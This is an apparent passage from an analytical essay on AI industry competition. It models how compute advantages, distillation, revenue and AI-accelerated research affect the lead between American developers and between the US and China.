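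SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* argues that averages also hide a cycle. A leading company finds a new method, such as training models to reason, and jumps ahead. Other developers then work out what it did, and the gap closes until the next jump. In the formula for the lead, the new method raises the leader's starting level, a, until rivals copy it. A lag measured just after a jump therefore reflects the new method more than any company's budget.

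### Turnover at the top

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch AI's index in February 2024. By June 2026, when Anthropic's Fable 5 took it, first place had passed to a new model 17 times, and the median model had held it for 47 days. This count uses Epoch AI's scores up to November 2025 and a later edition of its table after that. Fable 5's score comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026).

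New models rarely stayed in first place for long, and in seven of the 17 changes one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI, which probably had the most compute at the end of 2025, held first place for about three quarters of the period, Google for less than a fifth and Anthropic for 40 days.

The lead should change often among companies with similar budgets. OpenAI had about 10% more computing capacity than Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. If effective compute grows by a factor of 14 a year, the lead-time formula converts this advantage to a lead of 13 days, much less than the usual time between one company's releases. The company that released a model most recently would therefore often be ahead.

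Some of the changes may not be real. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in Epoch AI's earlier table and 0.3 points behind in the later one, but the 90% intervals around such scores are about ten points wide.

### Company spending and rank

The table lists the computing capacity of four American developers at the end of 2025 and the models they released between February and April 2026. The last column shows the expected gap if each tenfold difference in compute corresponds to 9 index points, the average slope for the Llama models.

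| Developer | Capacity, in millions of H100 equivalents | Model | Index score | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | GPT-5.5 | 158.2 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

The four scores fall in the same order as the companies' compute, and the gaps between them are small, as expected if returns to compute are logarithmic. But the uncertainty intervals of all four scores overlap, and the order changed in June, when Fable 5 scored about 160 and put Anthropic, third in compute, ahead of OpenAI.

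Meta's record shows how unstable these gaps are. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, the best version scored 11 points below the leading model. OpenAI had passed that score seven months earlier, and a DeepSeek model released two weeks before Llama 4 also scored higher. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind the frontier, so Meta's budget is unlikely to explain both results.

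SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has also spent heavily without taking first place. In February 2025 it released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates used about ten times as much training compute as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week later. Claude scored 3 points higher, although its score comes from a version that reasoned at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 120 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out less than five months later and scored 1 point lower. If both models had followed the same curve relating compute to score, the gap should have been about 17 points, even after allowing for five months of better algorithms.

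xAI trained Grok 4 with far more compute than OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet xAI had the smallest total computing capacity of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, and OpenAI had 2.8 times as much. A company that puts an unusually large share of its chips into one training run has fewer left for experiments. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments, so the size of the final run is a poor guide to the total research effort.

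Capital expenditure is an even worse guide. Meta planned to invest as much as $135 billion in 2026, up to 2.7 times the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spending on compute that year. But at the end of 2025, Meta's AI laboratory had only 57% of OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips but don't give all of them to their AI laboratories. SpaceX rents out some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Developers also use part of their capacity to serve customers.

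DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company following the leaders at low cost. Its R1 model appeared in January 2025, a month after OpenAI's o1, and scored 3 points lower. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. A tenfold difference should have produced a gap of about 9 points. By December 2025, DeepSeek had fallen further behind, with its V3.2 model 9 points below Gemini 3 Pro, at a level that OpenAI had passed more than seven months earlier.

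### The compute gap between the United States and China

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 blog post, starts from a tenfold American advantage in total computing power and equates it with a lead of one to two years. Newer estimates of the ratio are somewhat lower. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), a ratio of about 7 to 1.

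Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had smuggled between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's total, which would put that total at about 2 million, only slightly more than OpenAI alone was using. The figures for China in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leave out smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. If smuggled chips are a third of the true total, leaving them out inflates the ratio of American to Chinese compute by half.

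The ratio could change quickly. Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no chip smuggling, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed sales of advanced chips to China. China's own chip production cannot yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

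National totals also include chips that no leading developer can use, but comparisons of companies and of individual models give similar or larger ratios. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 took about 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026.

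### The predicted lag and the observed one

With a 7.2-fold advantage and effective compute growing by a factor of 14 a year, the lead-time formula gives

ln 7.2 / ln 14 = 1.97 / 2.64 = 0.75 years

or 9 months. A follower whose effective compute grows more slowly needs longer.

| American advantage in compute | Predicted lag at growth of 14 times a year | At 10 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
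| 2 times (advanced chips on sale to China) | 3 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7.2 times (Epoch AI's shares since 2022) | 9 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 10 times (Astral Codex Ten) | 10.5 months | 12 months | 8 months |
| 31 times (2026 additions without smuggling) | 16 months | 18 months | 12 months |

Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which corresponds to growth of 10 times a year for one year and 3.2 times a year for two. The two-year figure is therefore too pessimistic about China unless progress slows sharply.

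The observed lag has been shorter than most of these predictions. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months on Epoch AI's index, with a range of 4 to 14 months. American developers made every model that took first place.

Estimates for 2026 depend heavily on the test. In May, Amodei said that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited the model's results on key benchmarks as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. In Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 objected that the list had no tests of cyber skills or serious mathematics, and estimated several lags for the same model.

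| Method | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (weighted toward everyday work), compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| The same index, from fitted trends | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| The same index, from fitted trends | 6.1 months |
| Wait until a Chinese model reaches the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 11 months |

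The formula defines lead time as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Only the last row estimates this; the others measure how long ago American models were at Kimi K3's level. The two measures are equal only if both sides progress at the same steady pace. If American compute grows faster, the backward measure gives a shorter lag, and it also misses any jump the leader has just made. The forward estimate is therefore the one to compare with the formula, and it agrees well with the predicted 9 to 10.5 months. It is also the least certain, because it extends past trends and relies on an estimated score of 161 for Mythos Preview.

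Agreement at one spending ratio is weak evidence for a logarithm. Suppose that a tenfold advantage brings a 6-month lead. A hundredfold advantage would then bring 12 months on a logarithmic curve, but five and a half years if the lead grew in proportion to the extra spending. Testing these predictions requires comparisons at very different ratios, but nearly all the comparisons between American and Chinese developers involve ratios of around ten, and Epoch AI guesses that the overall compute gap has not changed much over time. The budgets of American companies differ by less than a factor of three, which is too little to distinguish their leads from noise.

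### What followers get from leaders

The formula assumes that a follower gets nothing from the leader except its methods. But followers also train on the outputs of leaders' models, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion are enough to transfer much of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 to another model.

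The gain varies a lot between tests. Distilling R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models cut the training compute needed for a given score severalfold on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and by a factor of hundreds or more on a mathematics test. Across broad sets of tasks the savings seem closer to severalfold, though the evidence is thin. Small models also lose much of the teacher model's knowledge. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 59.1% for a distilled model with 14 billion parameters and 33.8% for one with 1.5 billion.

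Anson Ho, who wrote the analysis, thinks two other ways to make up for a tenfold disadvantage, better algorithms and copying, don't favour the poorer developer much. Researchers at small companies may find better algorithms, but large companies can pay more for talent and test more ideas. Small companies can copy methods, as academics did when they nearly reproduced DeepMind's protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 within seven months, but large companies can copy too, especially from open models. He guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it.

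A small change to the formula shows what this does to the lag. If help from the leader multiplies the follower's effective compute by h, then

Lead time = ln(R1 / (h × R2)) / ln G

With a tenfold spending ratio, growth of 14 times a year and an h of 3, the lag is 5.5 months instead of 10.5.

Zhipu AI, one of the two companies that Anthropic outspent tenfold, seems to have done at least this well. Its GLM-5.1 reached the score of Claude Opus 4.5 in April 2026, less than four and a half months after Anthropic released that model. By the formula, a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's compute needs an h of about 4 to follow that closely. This calculation overstates Zhipu's disadvantage in compute, because Anthropic's spending includes the cost of serving many more customers.

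Even a follower that copies perfectly will lag behind the leader. Ho points out that after working out what the leader did, the follower must still run its own training, which he puts at about three months. A lag of four or five months could therefore be mostly copying and training time, in which case doubling the follower's budget would change it little. The logarithmic formula doesn't include this delay.

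### Models that companies hold back

All these lags compare release dates, but leading companies may use a model long before they release it. According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it on 7 April with restricted access, and released Fable 5, which had a similar score, to the public on 9 June. Employees thus had a model of this level about three and a half months before the public did, which is nearly as long as the average lag of open-weight models.

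A follower that releases its models as soon as they are ready will look closer to the leader than it is if the leader holds its models back. scaling01 thinks the true gap could be another month longer because safety testing is more thorough in the United States, and suspects that Kimi K3 seemed to catch up because American companies were holding back their best models. Nobody outside the companies can check this, and Chinese developers may also have unreleased models.

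### How much comes from a company's own methods

Mertens and colleagues' study gives the best available estimate of how much compute matters compared with proprietary methods. In the full sample, differences in training compute explain 32% of the variation in MMLU-Pro test scores, and lasting differences between companies explain 14%. Nearly half comes from differences between individual models that compute, date and company don't explain. Among major developers, compute explains 45% of the variation.

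At the top of the ranking, the share due to compute is much larger. Between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30% to 85% after correction for guessing, a gain of 2.5 in the log-odds of a right answer. Mertens and colleagues attribute 2.9 to compute, which would have been enough to produce the entire gain by itself. They attribute another 0.7 to methods that the whole field shared and 0.3 to companies' own methods. These figures add up to more than 2.5 because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than expected for its maker and date, which reduced the gain by 1.3.

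This result concerns two models that differed about 5,000-fold in compute. Rivals in the same month differ far less in compute, so methods can matter more to the lead between them than to progress over two years. In the main regression, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. OpenAI's estimated advantage in methods over DeepSeek is 0.52, equivalent to almost five times the compute. This estimate contradicts the common belief that DeepSeek gets more from its chips than American companies do, but it is too imprecise to rule out equal efficiency, and the sample does not include R1.

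The 41-fold spread in efficiency between models from the same company corresponds to a difference of 1.27 in log-odds. A tenfold increase in compute would add less than that. A developer with half its rival's budget could therefore take the lead with one unusually good training run and lose it with the next.

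## Evidence on whether a lead pays for its own growth

The formula for the lead takes each developer's budget as given, but a better model earns more money and can help its developer's researchers build the next one. Both effects give the leader more resources for the next round, so a small lead might grow by itself even if returns to spending are logarithmic.

### When a lead compounds

Suppose that capability follows the logarithmic curve, Q = b ln R, and that each developer's next budget grows exponentially with the capability of its present model:

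Next budget = B × e^(cQ)

Here c measures how strongly resources respond to capability, and B is the same for both developers. Putting the first equation into the second gives a next budget of B × R^(bc). A spending ratio of x therefore becomes

x^(bc)

in the next round. The product bc has a simple meaning: a developer that spends 1% more now will have about bc% more to spend next time. It doesn't depend on the units of capability. The table follows a developer that starts with four times its rival's budget.

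| bc | Ratio at the start | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 5.3 | 7.4 | 31 |

The lead in capability is multiplied by bc each round, so it shrinks if bc is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Diminishing returns make b small, but bc can still exceed 1 if c is large enough.

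Even a loop that is too weak to compound magnifies a lasting advantage. Suppose one developer always gets twice as much money as its rival for the same capability, perhaps because a parent company adds to its revenue. The ratio of their spending then settles at 2^(1/(1 − bc)), which is 4 if bc is 0.5 and 32 if bc is 0.8.

When budgets come entirely from sales and developers split the market according to Tullock's formula, bc equals the decisiveness k. The compute split in Amodei's example corresponded to a k of 0.75, at which a richer developer's advantage slowly disappears.

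### How much revenue a point of capability brings

In *Three Observations*, Altman calls the growth of value with intelligence "super-exponential". If the growth were exponential, c would be constant, so this third observation means that c rises as models improve. In that case bc would eventually pass 1 however small b was.

He was writing about value to society, though, and a developer can reinvest only what it collects. The chip analyst Dylan Patel, in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), said that users keep most of the value. His example was the trading firm Jane Street, which he thinks makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic earns by selling them. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues, cites a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of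 AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

In August 2026, the forecasters at the AI Futures Project reported that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index, or about 17% per point. At the average Llama slope, ten times the compute adds about 9 points, which is 9/15 of a tenfold increase in revenue on the logarithmic scale. So bc is about 0.6, and ten times the compute now brings about four times the revenue later.

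The answer changes if better algorithms count as a result of the developer's spending. According to Epoch AI, the capability frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while training compute grew about fivefold a year and training costs rose 3.5-fold a year.

| What counts as the return to spending | Index points per tenfold increase | bc |
|---|---|---|
| More compute with the same methods (Llama average) | 9 | 0.6 |
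| More compute, compared across models of all dates (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15 | 1.0 |
| All progress, credited to the growth of training compute | 20 | 1.3 |
| All progress, credited to the growth of training costs | 26 | 1.7 |

The last two rows are too high for a contest between rivals, because they credit a developer's budget with every method it read about in others' papers. The first row is too low for a developer that pays for research and keeps the results secret. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns parameter r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. With an r of 1, complete secrecy would double the return to spending and raise bc from 0.6 to 1.2. Whether a lead compounds through revenue may therefore depend on how well a developer keeps its methods secret.

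These values of bc all rely on the tenfold-per-15-points figure, which describes a trend over time without showing its cause. Revenue and capability rose together while customers were also learning what AI could do. Amodei said in Dwarkesh Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential* that large companies adopted the programming tool Claude Code many months after start-ups, because lawyers and security staff had to approve it first. Some of this year's revenue therefore comes from last year's capability. The AI Futures Project adds that its figure does not account for changes in profit margins or in the share of compute that serves customers, and that revenue might not grow exponentially with the index even if those stayed fixed.

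The estimate also depends on which company is used. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of about threefold a year for AI companies in general and treat Anthropic, whose revenue grew tenfold, as an outlier. If revenue triples and the gain is 14 points each year, a tenfold rise in revenue takes 29 points, and bc in the first row falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

A more basic problem is that a trend over time does not separate the effect of having a better model than rivals from the effect of all models improving. If every developer's model gains 15 points and every developer's revenue rises tenfold, the ratio between their budgets does not change. For a lead to compound, a better model must earn more than its rivals do at the same time. Altman's second observation suggests that it would. He wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, so a developer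 whose model does not improve can soon charge little for it.

Research on what customers will pay for a slightly better model is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues mention an experiment in which people said how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots. Their answers implied benefits well above the companies' revenue. But the experiment compared having a chatbot with having none, whereas competition between developers depends on differences of a few index points.

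Dylan Patel's figures allow a rough comparison of revenue from models available at the same time. He said that leading developers earn $30 million to $40 million a year from each megawatt of computing capacity, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million. Renting a megawatt costs $10 million to $15 million, and anyone who downloads an open model such as Moonshot's Kimi and sells access to it can earn slightly more than the rental cost. The best closed models therefore earn 2 to 3.5 times as much per megawatt as a good open one. In May 2026 the average gap between closed and open models was about 8 index points, which implies that revenue per megawatt rises tenfold for every 15 to 27 points.

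This range includes the AI Futures Project's figure, but the comparison is imperfect. Companies that host open models sell the same product, so competition drives the price down to their costs. Closed models also come with software and support that customers pay for.

### Profits from serving models

A developer with four times its rival's chips can also serve four times as many requests. If customers are queuing for both developers, its revenue is four times as large before it charges anything extra for quality. The exponent for total revenue is 1 plus the exponent for revenue per megawatt, which is between 0.3 and 0.6 in the comparison above. A fourfold advantage would therefore grow to about six- to ninefold in one round. If customers are scarce and chips plentiful, extra chips bring in nothing, and the developer's only revenue advantage is the premium it can charge for quality.

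Dylan Patel said that in a market short of chips, a developer can spend $10 on capacity to serve customers, take in $50 and put all of the profit into training. Leading developers mostly lost money until 2026. Anthropic first made a profit in the second quarter of that year, and Patel thought OpenAI might do so in the third. Before then, a lead funded growth by attracting investors, who can just as easily pay for a follower's chips if they expect it to catch up.

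The price of compute determines how strong this loop is. If a megawatt brings in $50 million of revenue and costs $13 million, the profit from each megawatt serving customers pays for nearly three megawatts of training. At a cost of $25 million it pays for one, and at $40 million for a quarter of one. Dylan Patel said SpaceX had already charged between $25 million and $40 million a megawatt for capacity it rented to Anthropic and Google, enough to recover its investment within a year. He expects memory makers and other suppliers to raise their prices too.

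The effect of expensive compute on a follower depends on whether it rents or owns its chips. A follower that rents and earns only $15 million per megawatt cannot afford to pay $25 million, so it has to shrink. One that owns its chips can rent them to the leader. Anthropic rents chips from SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with Claude, so part of what Anthropic earns from its lead now goes to a rival. He expects most compute to sell for less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027, because builders usually need a customer's commitment before they can borrow.

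He also expects developers to use a growing share of their compute for research, even as each megawatt that serves customers earns more. He estimates that they now use 60% for research and training and 40% for customers. If he is right, developers value faster progress more than current sales.

### AI systems that do AI research

A better model can also speed up its developer's research directly, without first earning money. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of this loop by multiplying three numbers: the returns parameter r, the percentage by which one more index point raises research effort, and the index points gained from each 2.7-fold (one natural logarithm) improvement in algorithmic efficiency. They take the last to be 6.5, which matches the 15 points per tenfold increase in the table above. With an r of 1, the product exceeds 1 if each index point raises research effort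 by more than 15%. Progress would then keep accelerating even if the developer stopped adding staff and chips.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI saved programmers any time. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive, and a 9% gain for each of the 16 points compounds to about that much. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer was very likely too high. They conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, although they appear to be getting stronger.

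The conclusion depends on the other two numbers. At the Llama slope of 9 points per tenfold increase, the threshold rises from 15% to 26%, and the loop is far too weak. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms, including methods used after the main training run, improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. That would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below their estimate of 9%.

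Their paper also describes ways in which a strong loop could weaken. If training has two steps that cost the same and AI can improve only one, then even making that step free only halves the total cost. Researchers may also have to wait for experiments, or for enough compute to use a new algorithm. AI may become good at problems whose answers are easy to check without getting better at the work most customers pay for, in which case the leader's research would speed up without its revenue growing faster.

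Until the autumn of 2026, data from the companies suggested that AI was speeding up AI research only modestly. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Also in September, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*.

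### METR's study of Anthropic

Newer evidence points to a larger effect. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and published its report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models had gained index points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

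The estimate depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that it rose from at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the documentation for Haiku 5.5, and then to 1.9 once METR included more unreleased models. He writes that one could still argue from public models alone that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

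Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real gains, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

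Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The company as a whole was going only about twice as fast, so if the answers were even roughly right, something other than researchers' time must now limit progress.

A doubling of speed doesn't mean that the loop has passed the threshold. Let s be the strength of the loop, so that each point a developer gains from new staff and chips leads to s more points through faster research. Those lead to s² more, and so on. If s is below 1, the total is

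1 + s + s² + … = 1 / (1 − s)

and progress eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times its former speed. A speed-up of 1.9 needs an s of only 0.47, and METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to values between 0.23 and 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' figures give an s of a little under 0.6, which would eventually speed up progress by a factor of about 2.3. METR's finding is therefore compatible with their view that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

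It is also compatible with the opposite view, because the loop has had little time to work and a developer with an s above 1 would pass through a speed-up of 1.9 on its way to higher ones. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to see whether the pace keeps rising while staff and compute grow no faster than before. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said that its view had changed several times and that it was not confident.

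Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an AI that could take over AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The group titled its November update *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a system arriving in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. The group's August model includes a limit that slows very fast progress, since a developer has to train a new AI model before benefiting from better algorithms.

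### Whether rivals speed up too

METR studied only one company, and a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. If one developer went from 14 index points a year to 1.9 times that pace while a rival stayed at 14, its lead would grow by almost 13 points a year. That is more than it could gain from having ten times its rival's compute, at the Llama slope.

Other developers also say they are speeding up. The Random Archivist's newsletter post *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement). The post also reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that AI was already helping the company train and release models faster. Both statements are Google's description of itself, and neither includes a measurement comparable to METR's.

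A follower can also use the leader's model for its own research once that model is on sale. The leader can prevent this by holding the model back, but then it earns nothing from it. Dylan Patel said revenue per megawatt might stop rising if developers do not release their best models, because competitors' models would become good enough to take their customers. While its best model stays ahead, a developer has to choose between using it to widen its technical lead and selling it to pay for more chips.

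In Cunningham and colleagues' fuller model, the strengths of the two loops add up, so loops that are too weak alone may be strong enough together. At the Llama slope and an r of 1, the research loop has a strength of about 0.34. Revenue that pays for training compute adds 0.6, using the AI Futures Project's figure. Revenue also pays for experiments, which adds about 0.4 if two thirds of research money is spent on compute. The total is about 1.3, or about 0.9 if threefold yearly revenue growth replaces the AI Futures Project's figure. Cunningham and colleagues left the economic loops out of their own estimate, partly because those loops work more slowly.

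### The case for a decisive economic advantage

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (March 2026) asks whether such loops could make one country's or bloc's lead permanent. It models a leader and a follower that differ in AI capability, how widely their economies use AI, and computing infrastructure. A lead can compound in three ways. AI can speed up AI research. Wide use can produce data that improve the models, and better models lead to wider use (the "development flywheel"). Income from AI can pay for more chips, which bring in more income (the "hardware moat"). The hardware moat can work even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because the leader can still build data centres faster than anyone else.

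The report tested 4,000 combinations of assumptions and counted those in which the leader's income from AI reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40% and 60% met both conditions, depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly each side could adjust its investment. Faster AI research contributed in 96% of these cases, and the median time to reach this point was about ten years. Only 82 of the 4,000 combinations met both conditions without faster AI research, nearly all through the hardware moat, and they took about 14.5 years.

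These percentages depend on the ranges chosen for the report's assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Different ranges could have put far fewer combinations above the threshold. The report says that its results are not calibrated forecasts. It also leaves out third countries and alliances, and it measures income, not military or political power.

Its more useful finding may be that the success of a follower's response depends heavily on what drives the lead. One response slowed the leader's research and limited its access to the means of expansion. When the follower began this response at a fivefold income gap, it avoided a decisive outcome in over 90% of the cases driven by accumulated income, but in only 12% of those driven by faster AI research. A weak early response generally worked better than a strong late one.

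### Diffusion and the supply of compute

Historically, followers have mostly eroded the leader's advantage. *Decisive Economic Advantage* itself begins with two examples, Britain's monopoly in machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. Other countries eroded both by copying, in Britain's case despite its active efforts to prevent it.

Under the leakage formula from the section on historical data, a small amount of copying can stop a lead from compounding. If bc is 1.2, a fourfold spending advantage would compound without copying. But if a tenth of each developer's effort reaches its rival, the effective ratio is 4.1 to 1.4, or 2.9, and the next budget ratio is 2.9^1.2, or 3.6. The advantage keeps shrinking in later rounds. If bc is 1.5, with the same leakage, the advantage grows but levels off at a ratio of about 15. As long as some fixed share of the leader's work leaks out, the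 spending ratio can't grow forever, whatever the value of bc.

Chinese developers are the main current example. Dylan Patel estimated that the leading ones, apart from ByteDance, have 100 to 200 megawatts of compute each, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. At the Llama slope, a compute ratio of 25 to 50 should produce a lead of 13 to 15 index points. The average gap between open and closed models in 2026 was only about 8 points. Patel did not think the difference in compute mattered much yet, partly because even Anthropic's largest training run used less than 200 megawatts at a time.

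He does expect national shares of compute to keep diverging for some years. In 2022 the United States added 45 to 50% of the world's new computing capacity and China 30 to 35%. By 2026 the figures were about 70% and less than 10%. He attributes this shift to export controls and American investors' greater willingness to back start-ups, though compounding would produce a similar pattern. He thinks China could add 50 gigawatts in 2029, but its chips would make that equivalent to only about 20 gigawatts of American capacity.

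The supply of compute will also limit the leaders' growth. OpenAI and Anthropic each had about 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and were on course for more than 5 by the end of the year. If each kept tripling its capacity every year, they would together have over 100 gigawatts at the end of 2028, about half of the world's total on Dylan Patel's projections. Tripling again would require more than all the AI compute he expects to exist a year later. The machines that print advanced chips need mirrors from one company, Carl Zeiss, which takes years to increase production. Extra revenue can therefore raise the price of compute much faster than it can increase the supply.
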